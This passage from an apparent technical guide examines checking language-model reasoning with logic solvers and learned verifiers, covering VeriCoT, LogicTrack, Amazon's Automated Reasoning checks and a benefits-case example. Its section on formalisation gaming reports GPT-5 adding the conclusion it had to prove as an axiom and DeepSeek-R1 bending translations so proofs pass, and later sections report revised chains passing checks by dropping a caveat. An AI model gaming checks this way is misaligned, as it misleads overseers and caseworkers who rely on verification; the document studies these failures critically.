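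In an invented example, the prover refutes 4% of good steps and proves 30% of broken ones, and the translator fails on 5% of all steps. Halving the first two rates and adding the third gives a score of 2% + 15% + 5% = 22%. This matches a direct count. With 1,000 good steps and 1,000 broken ones, the prover refutes 40 good steps and proves 300 broken ones, and the translator fails on 100 steps, which makes 440 bad translations out of 2,000.

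A translator with the first two rates swapped, at 30% and 4%, would also score 22%. In a benefits office, one of the two translators would let through 30% of wrong steps and the other would send back 30% of good ones, so buyers should ask for the separate rates.

The score is a lower bound on the share of bad translations, so a high score shows that many are bad, but a low score proves little. A translator that turned every good step into 1 = 1 and every broken step into 1 = 2 would get the best possible score, 0%, even though its formulas kept none of the content. A weak prover also makes a translator look better, because a step counts as neither a false negative nor a false positive if the prover can't establish the formula or its negation. Most of these steps are calculations, so the results may not carry over to sentences about who lives with whom.

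### Translating several times

Comparing several translations with a solver, as in the dialysis audit and the entailment graphs, can expose mistakes that the translations don't share. Those methods are applied to rules, where there is time to spare, but a chatbot has to make the same comparison for every answer within seconds.

Amazon's commercial service, Automated Reasoning checks, works this way. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe the method behind it. The launch post, AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), walks through a mortgage example. A lender uploads its approval policy as a PDF. Once staff have reviewed the drafted rules and tried them on questions with expected results, the service can check a chatbot's answers to customers:

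1. Several language models, three by default, each translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion, using the policy's fixed list of variables.
2. For each pair of premise and conclusion, a solver counts how many of the translations entail "if the premise, then the conclusion". It ignores any translation that makes the premise contradictory, which rules out tricks like Kimina's impossible whole number.
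3. If fewer than all three agree, the service reports the translation as ambiguous and gives a situation on which two of them differ. The customer can lower this threshold.
4. If they agree, the solver tests the pair against the policy. The answer is "valid" if the rules and the premise entail the conclusion, "invalid" if they contradict it, and "satisfiable" if they do neither. If the premise itself contradicts the rules, the result is "impossible".

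A later version of the paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues, includes an example in which a chatbot tells a senior visitor that $35.40 isn't enough for a park ticket in the low season. The ordinary senior price is $35.75 with tax, but the park also sells $1 credits for 60 cents each. Using credits reduces the senior discount, but $15 of them still brings the total down to $35.34. Two Claude models accepted the chatbot's answer. The service returned "satisfiable", with one scenario in which the visitor gets in and one in which they don't.

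That result still depends on what "the final expense" means in the policy's 10% tax rule. The calculation applies the tax to what the visitor actually spends. If the tax applied to the ticket price before credits, the cheapest route with credits would cost $35.94, and the chatbot would have been right. All three translations matched on the visitor's question, but that could not establish what the park meant by "expense".

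Another family of methods translates the formula back into English. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* describes a system for Texas transport and wildlife law that turns a sentence into a formula and the formula back into English. It then formalises that English and checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, the system works out which translation went wrong and tries to repair it. This should catch careless translation, but it could easily miss silent correction. If the first formula changes 28 to 18, the new English and the second formula will also contain 18. Comparing the new English with the original sentence would expose the change, and *FOL-Proof* (2026) lists several systems that do this, some with a similarity score and some with a language model as judge.

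### What "up to 99%" measures

The launch post advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy". A shorter announcement, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". Neither defines the figure. The paper's matching number is for what it calls soundness, which is 1 minus the share of *all* decisions that are wrong approvals, so a checker that approved nothing would score 100%.

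An and colleagues tested the service on 563 questions and answers about policy documents, three times each, for 1,689 decisions. The right verdict was "valid" in 1,131 of them. When three translations all had to agree, the service approved 179 answers, 10 of them wrongly. Its soundness was 99.4%, because wrong approvals made up only 10 of the 1,689 decisions, but about one approval in 18 was wrong. The service also failed to confirm 962 of the 1,131 correct answers, or 85%, so "99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" does not mean that it confirms nearly all of them.

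| Method | Soundness | Precision | Correct answers confirmed | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three translations, all must agree | 99.4% | 94.4% | 169 (14.9%) | 10 |
| Three translations, two must agree | 99.2% | 93.2% | 191 (16.9%) | 14 |
| One translation | 98.4% | 92.2% | 317 (28.0%) | 27 |
| Three language-model judges, all must agree | 98.2% | 92.4% | 366 (32.4%) | 30 |

Using three translations instead of one removed 17 wrong approvals and 148 correct ones. Precision rose by only about two points, so most of the gain in soundness came from approving fewer answers. Language-model judges that used no formal logic had about the same precision as a single translation and approved a slightly larger number of correct answers.

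An and colleagues defend this trade-off. If a chatbot tells thousands of customers that they qualify for a loan, a wrong approval does real harm, while an unconfirmed answer can go to a member of staff. Their argument is reasonable, provided the operator has budgeted for staff to handle most of the correct answers too. The three translations also take 5 to 15 seconds per check.

Some of the losses in this test also came from the automatically drafted rules, which nobody had corrected, and not only from translating the answers. In a small case study of an airline's refund policy, several hours of human correction raised the share of correct answers that were confirmed from 25.0% to 45.5%, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. The study covered only 62 decisions, so the drop in wrong approvals could be luck.

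The service can also send its findings back to the chatbot so that it can revise its answers. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of "valid" answers from 9% to 46%, but the same service marked the revised answers. On the public questions, ten rounds raised the share from 10.5% to 23.6%. When An and colleagues had three language-model judges mark the final answers instead, soundness was 89.9%. Those judges make mistakes too, but a team that lets a model revise against a checker should measure the revised answers separately rather than assume the original 99% still applies.

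### Discarding translations with no single answer

*Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses the solver to discard bad translations before a vote. A language model first drafts several plans in plain English, each listing the people and objects in a puzzle, their possible values and how to turn each constraint into a formula. It then writes one program from each plan. Varying the plans produces different readings of the puzzle without the syntax errors that come from varying the code directly.

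The solver runs each program against the answer choices. Draft-and-Prune discards a program if no choice fits, because its formulas are contradictory, or if several fit, because its formulas are too loose. In one example, a program allowed answers A, B, D and E, so it had clearly lost a constraint. Draft-and-Prune then picks the final answer by a vote among the remaining programs' answers.

With GPT-4, this method solved 78.43% of a set of law school admission puzzles. The best earlier translation method, in which several agents debate the translation, solved 53.25%, and GPT-4 reasoning in ordinary language solved 35.06%. These are large gains for an old model with no extra training.

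Draft-and-Prune depends on knowing that exactly one choice is right, which is guaranteed on an exam but not in a benefits office. If Charlie's file doesn't record where he lives, an accurate translation should leave both "qualifies" and "does not qualify" open. Draft-and-Prune would discard that translation and keep any that had filled the gap with a guess. An office could still discard translations that contradict themselves and send the undecided ones to a caseworker.

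A second weakness of pruning is that it could favour inaccurate translations of puzzles that contain mistakes. An accurate translation of such a puzzle may have no single answer and so be pruned, while one that accidentally corrects the mistake could be kept. Ni and colleagues found labelling mistakes in the law school puzzles and built a corrected set, but they don't examine whether pruning favours translations that correct mistakes.

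### Do models bend the formulas to get a proof?

Voting and pruning assume that translation errors are accidents. But when one model writes both the formulas and the proof, it could also change the problem until a proof goes through. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, call this formalisation gaming. They define it as any translation error, regardless of intent, that lets a proof succeed when an accurate translation would not have allowed it.

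One study tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems, each with premises in English and a conclusion to label true, false or uncertain. The model was told in some runs to prove the conclusion true and in others to prove it false. If the premises are consistent and the translations accurate, at most one of these attempts can succeed. On the larger of two datasets, both succeeded for 7 to 11 of 203 problems, depending on the model and prompt. Most of those problems were faulty, usually because their premises were contradictory, and excluding them left at most four. Otherwise, the models generally reported that they couldn't find a proof.

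One prompt included a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. With the hint, 34.7% of the wrong answers that Kim and colleagues examined were based on a bad translation, compared with 16.0% without it. These percentages represent only 17 and 12 cases, so the evidence is weak, but there is no good reason to include such a hint in a real system's prompt.

Splitting the work into two stages gave worse results here, though it looks safer. The model first wrote the formulas, then wrote a proof with instructions not to change them. GPT-5 added new axioms in 107 of 909 runs. Kim and colleagues classified 105 of these, and in 59 the new axiom was the conclusion GPT-5 was supposed to prove. It tended to do this after earlier proof attempts had failed. On the larger dataset, the share of its "true" and "false" answers that were correct fell from about 94% to 70.5%.

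DeepSeek-R1 changed the formulas only twice, but it made its errors earlier, during translation. One problem had a premise about the *place* where somebody won and a conclusion about the *event*. DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its reasoning that treating the premise as a statement about the event "would make the theorem trivial", but its formula treated the premise that way, and Lean accepted the proof. GPT-5 translated the same premise correctly, could not prove the conclusion and added it as an axiom, but still answered "uncertain".

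Ordinary software can easily catch GPT-5's additions by comparing the formulas from the first stage with those in the finished proof. It can also prevent them by assembling the file itself, so that the model supplies only the proof. Neither measure helps with DeepSeek-R1's kind of error, because its formulas never changed. A language-model judge may not help either. In another problem, the judge failed to notice that DeepSeek-R1 had turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores.

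### A test to run before relying on a translator

FaithformBench's basic idea works on any system and needs no Lean. A team can run a small version in a day or two:

1. Collect 100 steps from old files that an experienced person has confirmed as correct.
2. Make a broken copy of each by changing one thing: a number, a comparison, an "and" to an "or", a "not", an exception.
3. Have a second person confirm that each broken step really no longer follows.
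4. Run all 200 through the complete system at its normal settings, and count how many broken steps pass and how many good ones fail.

The third job is easy to get wrong. Changing "In 2023 Charlie is 18 at most" to "17 at most" breaks the step, but changing it to "20 at most" doesn't, because anyone who is at most 18 is also at most 20.

The system should save the formula for every broken step that passes, because the count of such steps doesn't show why they passed, and each cause needs a different repair. If the formula has 18 where the sentence has 17, the translator silently corrected the error. If the formula is accurate, something else let the step pass, perhaps a search for missing premises like the one in Feng and colleagues' method. Someone should also read about two dozen formulas from good steps that passed, since semantic drift can leave both counts unchanged.

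Suppose 30 of the 100 broken steps pass and the model normally gets one step in 20 wrong. Out of 1,000 steps, about 50 will be wrong, and about 15 of those will pass as verified. Even if none of the 100 pass, the true pass rate for broken steps could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The broken steps should also resemble the mistakes the system's own model makes, so it is worth replacing the invented errors with real ones as staff find them.

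## Checking each step with a logic solver

Once a step is a formula, a program still has to decide what to compare it with, in what order, and what to call the result. Feng and colleagues set out a full procedure for this in VeriCoT, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. VeriCoT keeps a store of accepted formulas, empty at first, and takes the steps of a chain in order:

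1. A language model translates the step, using the vocabulary of the earlier formulas. If the vocabulary lacks something, the model declares new terms and tries again, up to three times. If that fails, VeriCoT labels the step untranslatable and moves on.
2. Z3 tests whether the store contradicts the formula. If so, VeriCoT labels the step a contradiction and keeps it out of the store.
3. Z3 tests whether the store entails the formula. If so, the step passes and joins the store.
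4. If the store does neither, a language model proposes extra premises in English, taken from the question, the source document or common knowledge, and translates them. VeriCoT drops any premise that clashes with the store.
5. Optionally, a language model judges the premises. It checks that the document supports a premise taken from it, and that a common-knowledge premise is acceptable in context.
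6. Z3 repeats the entailment test with the new premises added. If the formula still doesn't follow, VeriCoT labels the step ungrounded.

A chain passes only if all its steps pass.

The tests for contradiction and entailment amount to looking for two situations, one where the store and the step are all true, and one where the store is true and the step is false. Ganguly and colleagues use the same pair of tests and also check that the starting formulas are consistent, which gives four verdicts much like those of Amazon's service:

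| Can the step be true, given the store? | Can it be false, given the store? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Entailed |
| No | Yes | Contradicted |
| Yes | Yes | Possible but not forced |
| No | No | The store already contradicts itself |

Z3 sometimes returns no answer. *ExVerus* (2026), which concerns proofs about computer programs, points out that solvers of this kind are inherently incomplete for formulas with "for every" and "there exists", which are common in rules. Ganguly and colleagues record such a result as unresolved, but none of VeriCoT's three labels covers it. A similar system should include a label for this case. Otherwise, a timeout could easily be labelled "ungrounded", and staff would look for evidence that is already in the file.

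### Charlie's case in formulas

Here is the benefits case from the start, in lightly simplified notation:

| Step | Formula | Premise that VeriCoT adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | birthYear(Charlie) = 2005, and livesWith(Charlie, Bob), and parent(Bob, Charlie) | The same formula, from the question |
| 2 | age(Charlie, 2023) ≤ 18 | For any person x and year y, age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x), from common knowledge |
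| 3 | For any x, if age(x, 2023) ≤ 18 and x lives with a parent, then qualifies(x) | For any x, if age(x, 2023) < 21 and x lives with a parent, then qualifies(x), from the document |
| 4 | qualifies(Charlie) | None |

Step 2 illustrates most of the process. The first translation fails because the vocabulary from step 1 covers birth years and homes but not ages. The model then declares a function for a person's age in a given year and writes the formula. Once the premise about ages is in the store, Charlie can be at most 2023 − 2005 = 18, so Z3 cannot find an age that makes the step false.

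Step 3 passes in the same way with the document's rule, and step 4 follows from what the store already contains.

Even this example contains a small mistranslation, because the sentence in step 4 is about 2023 but qualifies(Charlie) has no year in it. This doesn't affect the answer to the current question. But if the office kept the stored formulas and asked about 2030, when Charlie will be 24 or 25, the old formula would still entail that he qualifies.

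### Why "at most 15" is unsupported

The altered step 2, "Charlie is at most 15", is consistent with the premises but doesn't follow from them. The age premise sets only an upper limit, so Z3 can find one situation where Charlie is 14 and another where he is 17. The step should therefore be labelled "ungrounded", rather than "contradiction" as Feng and colleagues label it.

Even if there were also a lower limit on his age, VeriCoT's published procedure would mislabel the step, because it tests for contradiction before it searches for premises. During that test, the store holds only step 1. The search would then add both limits, and the step would fail the final entailment test. VeriCoT would label it ungrounded, even though the premises now contradict it. Repeating the contradiction test after the search would fix this.

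In Charlie's case nobody is misled, because anyone can work out his age from the birth year. But suppose the file had no birth year, only a note that he was at most 18. A caseworker who read "contradicted" would think the file ruled out 15 or younger, and might approve him for a grant restricted to over-15s. If she read "ungrounded" instead, she would know that she still needed a document to establish whether he was over 15.

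The published procedure also adds ungrounded steps to the store, but not contradictions. This can't produce a false pass because the chain has already failed, but it makes later labels harder to interpret. If an ungrounded step contradicts the premises added with it, the store becomes inconsistent, and every later step that is successfully translated gets labelled a contradiction. Otherwise, later steps may pass only because the store includes a failed step. A report for a caseworker should mark any step that depends on a failed one.

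### Pass rate and precision

The pass rate is the share of chains in which every step passes, and precision is the share of those passed chains whose final answer is correct. Feng and colleagues measured both with Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, a model from 2024. They used 400 ProofWriter puzzles, which are small artificial sets of facts and rules, 340 biomedical questions from BioASQ and 367 US tax-law questions from a set called SARA. The last column below follows from their other figures:

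| Test set | Pass rate | Precision | Accuracy without checking | Correct among failed chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% | about 61% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% | about 80% |
| SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% | about 79% |

On the puzzles, answers whose chains pass the check are right 94% of the time, compared with 61% for the rest. On the biomedical and tax questions, the difference is much smaller and may be partly luck. Only about 56 tax chains passed, so the true share of passed answers that are right could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 94%. That range includes the model's 80% accuracy without checking.

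At these rates, 152 of 1,000 tax cases pass, about 132 with right answers and 20 with wrong ones. The other 848 get no assurance, but about 668 of their answers are also right, so a failed check is hardly any evidence that an answer is wrong.

A checker can easily get high precision by passing very few reasoning chains. With its premise search switched off, VeriCoT had 100% precision on the puzzles but passed only 3.3% of them, about 13 chains. A simpler method that classifies and translates the steps together reached 94.1% precision on tax law while passing 4.8% of chains.

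Feng and colleagues also compared VeriCoT with Explanation-Refiner, a system from *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* (2024). Explanation-Refiner uses the proof assistant Isabelle to try to prove a hypothesis from a written explanation, and has a language model rewrite the explanation when the proof fails. On tax law, it passed 6.8% of chains with 92.0% precision. It was more precise than VeriCoT but passed fewer than half as many chains. In 1,000 cases, it would approve 63 correct answers, compared with 132 for VeriCoT. The comparison is a little unfair because Explanation-Refiner's designers built it to explain why one sentence follows from another, not to audit a chain of thought.

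### How a passed chain can still be wrong

The proof is only as good as the premises the model finds for it. Feng and colleagues had a language model judge those premises:

| Test set | Document premises that the document supports | Common-knowledge premises that are acceptable | Common-knowledge premises that the step needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 96.4% | 90.5% | 77.4% |
| BioASQ | 87.3% | 93.0% | 81.1% |
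| SARA (tax law) | 93.5% | 83.9% | 77.0% |

They describe these scores as high, which is true for single premises, but a chain may depend on several. If a tax chain uses three common-knowledge premises and the errors are independent, the judge has a 41% chance of rejecting at least one. The judging is optional, and the published pass rates do not seem to depend on it. The judge is also a language model, so people might give different scores.

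In one of the published tax examples, Alice paid Bob $3,200 for farm work, and the question is whether section 3306(c)(1) of the tax code applies to his employment. VeriCoT accepted the premise that anyone who performs agricultural labor is covered by that section and classified it as common knowledge, even though it more or less answers the legal question. A reader who skims the common-knowledge list for oddities like "the sky is purple" could easily miss it, so a system for legal reasoning should probably not allow common-knowledge premises that mention the statute.

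A chain can also pass because it omits a rule that would undermine its conclusion. VeriCoT adds a sentence from the source document to its store only when a step needs support. If the benefits document also said that children in paid apprenticeships don't qualify, and Charlie's chain cited only the general rule, nothing in the procedure would make the solver check the exception.

Something like this happened in one of the puzzles, where a step claimed that the mouse eats the tiger and that no other animal eats anything. But the source includes the statement that the rabbit eats the dog. VeriCoT rejected the step as ungrounded, which was enough to fail the chain. It did not report a contradiction, because the fact about the rabbit was not in the store when it checked for contradictions. An office whose rules are already in logic, as in the earlier sections, can avoid this problem by loading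 all of them before the first step.

Finally, the formula may be weaker than the sentence. In the same puzzle, the last step concludes that the mouse visits the rabbit, but its formula means only that *if* the mouse is big and big animals visit the rabbit, then the mouse visits the rabbit. That is true in every possible situation, so Feng and colleagues' solver was bound to pass it. A simple safeguard is to test each formula against an empty store, with no premises, and flag any that passes.

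### What happens when the model revises

When a chain failed, Feng and colleagues showed the model its steps, the formulas, the premises and the error labels, asked for a better chain, and checked that one too:

| Test set | Pass rate | Precision | Accuracy of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% → 60.1% | 94.1% → 90.1% | 75.8% → 74.1% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% → 33.4% | 84.3% → 86.3% | 81.4% → 82.0% |
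| SARA (tax law) | 15.2% → 25.2% | 87.0% → 85.5% | 80.0% → 81.4% |

Adding the premise judge's comments to the feedback made little difference. Pass rates rose by 8 to 15 points, which Feng and colleagues present as a clear success, but accuracy barely changed. For the most part, the model learned to write chains that pass the check for answers it would have given anyway. That still has some value, because a correct answer is more useful with a checkable argument. However, the extra passes are not always as trustworthy as the original ones. On the puzzles, about 78% of the chains that passed only after revision had the right answer, compared with 94% of those that passed the first time.

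The same pattern is stronger in the version of VeriCoT with no premise search. After revision, its pass rate on the puzzles rose from 3.3% to 30.7%, while its answer accuracy fell from 75.8% to 72.4%.

Each retry also gives a wrong answer another chance to pass. In an invented example, a model is right in 80% of cases, and each attempt has a 20% chance of passing if the answer is right and a 5% chance if it is wrong. After one attempt, 94% of the chains that pass are right. With up to ten attempts, the figure drops to 90%, and with up to 50 it drops to 81%, barely above the 80% expected without checking. The example assumes that attempts are independent and that the model keeps the same answer throughout. Real revisions are guided, so the numbers will differ, but a system that retries until something passes will eventually pass nearly everything.

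The published examples of successful revision are not very reassuring either. One question asks whether connexin hemichannels, a kind of pore in cell membranes, can deliver drugs. In its first chain, the model stated that these pores admit only molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass) and also that they admit large therapeutic molecules, and VeriCoT correctly reported a contradiction. The revised chain is about one type of pore, Cx43, and passes. But under its formulas, Cx43 pores still admit every macromolecule, macromolecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons, and nothing heavier than 1,000 daltons gets through. Since the last step also asserts that a Cx43 pore exists, the formulas can all be true only if there are no macromolecules. Z3 allows that possibility, so it finds no contradiction. Hall and Eiers's check for dialysis rules, which asks whether a rule's condition can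 ever occur, would have exposed the problem.

In the tax example, the first chain included a caveat that Alice's being an American employer might raise jurisdictional issues that the quoted part of the statute doesn't address. VeriCoT couldn't translate "might" into logic, so the step failed. The model then deleted the caveat, and the chain passed. The answer was right, but a supervisor would probably have wanted to see the caveat.

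The same pressure exists in training. Feng and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a reward for correct answers, and then with an added reward for passing VeriCoT. On both the puzzles and the biomedical questions, the added reward raised the pass rate by about two points and lowered precision by about two. These runs lasted only four training steps, so the results are only suggestive. Using VeriCoT just to select training examples worked better on the puzzles, where accuracy reached 51.1% with chains that had passed, compared with 47.3% with randomly chosen ones.

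### Checking while the model reasons

VeriCoT checks a chain of reasoning after it is finished. In *LogicTrack*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) check each step before the model continues, because a user may read or act on flawed reasoning before a later check finds the flaw, and because one bad step can lead to errors in later steps. The second reason applies everywhere, especially to long chains, but the first doesn't apply to an office that holds every decision until the check is done.

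In LogicTrack, the model writes each step in three parts: the facts it uses, any background explanation, and a new conclusion. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, translates the step, and Z3 tests it. LogicTrack then calculates a score:

score = λ × premise score + (1 − λ) × logic score

The premise score is 1 if the premises come from the case, the background explanation is acceptable and all of them can be true together. Otherwise it is 0. The logic score is 1 if the conclusion follows and 0 if the premises refute it or the translation never runs. If the solver can't determine whether the conclusion follows, the step gets partial credit. The weight λ balances the two scores. With equal weights, for example, a step that scores 0 on either part would get at most 0.5 in total.

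The model may continue if the step scores at least 0.8 and the average score so far is at least 0.5. Otherwise, it receives the error log and starts again from that step. If Charlie's chain contained "at most 15", for example, the model would have to rewrite that line before continuing. After two failed rewrites, LogicTrack accepts the best of the failed attempts so that the model can finish. A completed chain may therefore contain steps that failed the check, and the system has to report which ones.

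Hu and colleagues tested seven models on eight sets of reasoning problems. These are the averages for five of them, without and with LogicTrack:

| Model | Correct answers | Correct answers with every step verified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.7% → 78.5% | 21.5% → 46.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 68.5% → 70.4% | 26.1% → 39.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81.0% → 81.1% | 19.4% → 27.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1% → 56.8% | 9.2% → 32.8% |
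| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.0% → 75.1% | 23.8% → 41.4% |

As with VeriCoT's revisions, the number of verified answers rose far more than the number of correct ones. Some of the rise in verified answers comes from the method itself, because it uses the same translator and solver to select steps and to check the finished chain. Hu and colleagues do not report how many wrong answers had every step verified, so the method's precision cannot be compared with VeriCoT's.

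Their other figures provide a rough substitute. With GPT-4o-mini on tax law, LogicTrack verified about 90% of the steps behind right answers and about 87% of the steps behind wrong ones. On the ProofWriter puzzles, the shares were 80% and 61%. If every step had to pass, a single unverified step would fail the whole chain, so these shares understate how well such a rule would separate right answers from wrong ones. They still fit the pattern in Feng and colleagues' results, where checking separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well on artificial puzzles but only weakly on tax law.

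LogicTrack raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the tax questions from 60.3% to 73.2%, but most of this gain doesn't need a solver. Using the premise score alone gave 10.7 of the 12.9 points, and for Llama 3.1 8B it gave slightly more than the full system. Hu and colleagues have no comparison in which the model rewrites steps at random, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the checks and how much from having more attempts. With LogicTrack, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's share of unverified steps on tax law rose from 55.0% to 68.4%, and its accuracy fell by less than a point.

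The researchers also trained three models on about 6,000 reasoning records, many of which included a rejected step and its correction. The models learned to stop and correct themselves without the solver running. Llama's average accuracy reached 68.1%, compared with 56.8% with LogicTrack. But on tax law, 38.4% of its steps failed the check, about the same as before training (39.1%) and far more than with LogicTrack running (9.9%), so the training does not replace the checker.

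For most offices, checking afterwards is probably the better place to start. It leaves the model's first chain intact, so staff can see how often the model goes wrong without help, and they can change the model without rebuilding the checker. Checking during the reasoning makes more sense when chains are long and an early mistake wastes a lot of work. The system should then save every rejected attempt, because the final chain alone will make the model look more reliable than it is. Neither arrangement shows whether the answer actually came from the checked steps. Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026) address that question in *NSF-CoT*.

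### How far newer models change the picture

All these accuracy figures come from models that are now old, small or both. Ganguly and colleagues tested newer open models with Z3 on a set of benchmarks that includes ProofWriter. The largest, Qwen3.6-27B, was right in 99.1% of its attempts before special training, and it answered 97.7% of the problems correctly in all four attempts. The 75.8% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 scored on ProofWriter is therefore out of date.

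Better models should also translate better, so fewer good steps should fail because of translation errors. It is unclear how many more chains would pass, because Ganguly and colleagues' models use the solver to find an answer, whereas VeriCoT audits an argument already written in English, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of VeriCoT on 2026 models. There is some evidence that checking still helps strong models. *VeryTrace* (2026), which combines fixed checks with audits by a language model, reports gains on competition mathematics, planning and family-relationship puzzles, even for models specialised in reasoning.

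A more accurate model also makes the check harder to justify. If a model gets 970 of 1,000 tax questions right, passed chains have to be right more than 97% of the time for a pass to add confidence in the answer. If 848 chains still failed the check, staff reviewing them would spend nearly all their time confirming correct answers. A team with a strong model should compare the precision of passed chains with the model's overall accuracy on the team's own cases, rather than with a paper's figures.

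Using stronger models does not by itself solve the problem of exceptions that are never added to the store. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a survey of translation methods, describes solver feedback as rigorous but partial.

### What to do with a case that fails

A system can send a failed chain back for revision, refer the case to a person, or decline to answer. A system that declines to answer must not treat the applicant as refused, because about 79% of the failed tax chains had the right answer, and many of those answers will be "yes".

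The label should help decide which of these to do. Most failures in Feng and colleagues' tests were ungrounded steps, and the best response to one is often to get the missing fact. If nothing in the file supports "Charlie lives with Bob", the office should ask for proof of address. If it asks the model to rephrase the sentence instead, the new version may pass without that proof.

When the solver finds a contradiction, either the step or something already in the store is wrong, and the solver can't determine which. It can often identify a small group of formulas that clash, and the same survey suggests using that group to guide corrections. For example, a caseworker could read three or four sentences and see that the application form and the school record give different birth years. If two facts in the file clash, a person should resolve it, because a model told to produce a consistent chain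 can drop one of them.

Untranslatable steps should usually go to a person too. In Feng and colleagues' tests, revising them hardly reduced their number, and the tax example shows what can go wrong when a revision does make a step translatable. If Z3 gives no verdict, trying again with more time or a simpler formula makes sense before involving anyone.

Revision is most useful for slips in the wording or the arithmetic, where the facts are all there. Newer systems make it easier to aim. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025), a follow-up to Explanation-Refiner, sends the model the exact proof step that failed, and Singh, Cassel and colleagues (2026), in *VERGE*, use solver feedback to refine answers as well. Whatever the feedback, a few rules limit the damage:

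- Fix the number of revisions in advance. One is a sensible default.
- Keep the first chain and its labels in the record.
- Send the case to a person if the revised chain changes the answer, drops a caveat or adds a common-knowledge premise.
- Measure precision separately for chains that passed first time and chains that passed after revision.

The tax figures allow a rough comparison between the staff time revision saves and the wrong answers it lets through. If a caseworker needs ten minutes for each case the system can't assure, 848 cases in 1,000 take about 141 hours without revision. With revision, 252 chains pass instead of 152, so the work drops to about 125 hours. The system approves 84 more correct answers and about 16 more wrong ones, so the office saves roughly one hour of staff time for each additional wrong decision. That may be a fair tradeoff for sorting enquiries, but it is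 a poor one if each mistake leaves a family without benefits for a month.

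## Checking steps that cannot be put into logic

A solver accepts a step only if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and plenty of good reasoning doesn't meet that standard. Suppose a model writes that a patient has sudden chest pain, is short of breath and took a long flight yesterday, so she probably has a blood clot in the lung. All of those findings could be true and the diagnosis could still be wrong. The solver would return "possible but not forced" for this diagnosis, and also for an implausible one.

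Part of such a step may still be put into logic. Suppose the doctor puts the chance of a clot at 10% before any test, and a test is positive for 90% of patients with a clot and 20% of those without. A positive result then raises the chance to one in three. A solver can check that calculation, but not whether 10% was a sensible starting figure for this patient.

*VeriDx* (2026) requires a model that proposes a diagnosis to look for the evidence the disease calls for, distinguish the disease from similar ones, resolve contradictions, request tests that would separate the candidates, and justify stopping. Simple software can check whether a required test result is in the file, but deciding that a similar disease is now unlikely takes judgement. *LawThinker* (2026) divides legal reasoning similarly. It compares the text of a cited statute with a database, and uses a language model to judge whether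 the statute is relevant to the facts.

The remaining judgements go either to a person or to a learned verifier.

### Where the step labels come from

A process reward model is a learned verifier that scores single steps. It reads the problem and the earlier steps, and estimates whether the next step is right. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) contrasts it with an outcome reward model, which reads a whole solution and estimates the probability that the final answer is right.

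Most current versions descend from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023). A year earlier, Uesato and colleagues had compared the two kinds of training on grade-school mathematics and found little difference in accuracy. Lightman and colleagues used harder problems and far more labels. Human labellers marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions written by a version of GPT-4. They marked a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but did not, and negative otherwise. For most of the data, they stopped at the first negative step. The researchers mainly showed them solutions that the current verifier rated highly despite a wrong answer, since those contained mistakes it was missing.

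"Let's Verify Step by Step" tested its verifier by having a model write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems and letting the verifier pick one. Its choice was correct 78.2% of the time. On about 230 recent exam questions, with 100 solutions each, it chose correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote. These results are good, but they measure how well the verifier ranks many attempts, whereas an office with one chain of reasoning per case needs to know how often a chain that passes the verifier is right.

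Some of the mistakes the verifier missed are easy to follow. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to hers. The task is to find the probability that the bags have matching contents afterwards. The solution included only five ways to exchange balls of the same colour, one per colour. But after Alice's move Bob has two balls of that colour, so there are ten ways out of 30, and the correct answer is 1/3, not 1/6.

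Labelling steps by hand is expensive, so later projects automated it. Math-Shepherd, one of the methods covered in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, has a model finish the solution several times from a given step. It labels the step with the share of attempts that reach the known answer, so a step gets 0.75 if six of eight attempts reach it.

This shows whether a step can lead to the right answer, which, as *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out, is different from the step being right. In Charlie's case, nearly every ending that follows from "Charlie is at most 15" will still conclude that he qualifies, so the unsupported step gets a high label. The method also needs cases with known answers. People's labels still seem to matter for finding errors, since *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports very low scores for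 a verifier trained on automatically guessed labels.

### From scores to a verdict

In the simplest design, the verifier reads a step, and the step's score is the probability the verifier gives to the word "correct". Newer verifiers write an analysis before giving a verdict, but *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) found signs that they have often already decided by then. When Qwen3-8B wrongly accepted a step, its analysis tended to copy the faulty calculation instead of redoing it. When it wrongly rejected a step, it treated a quibble about style as an error.

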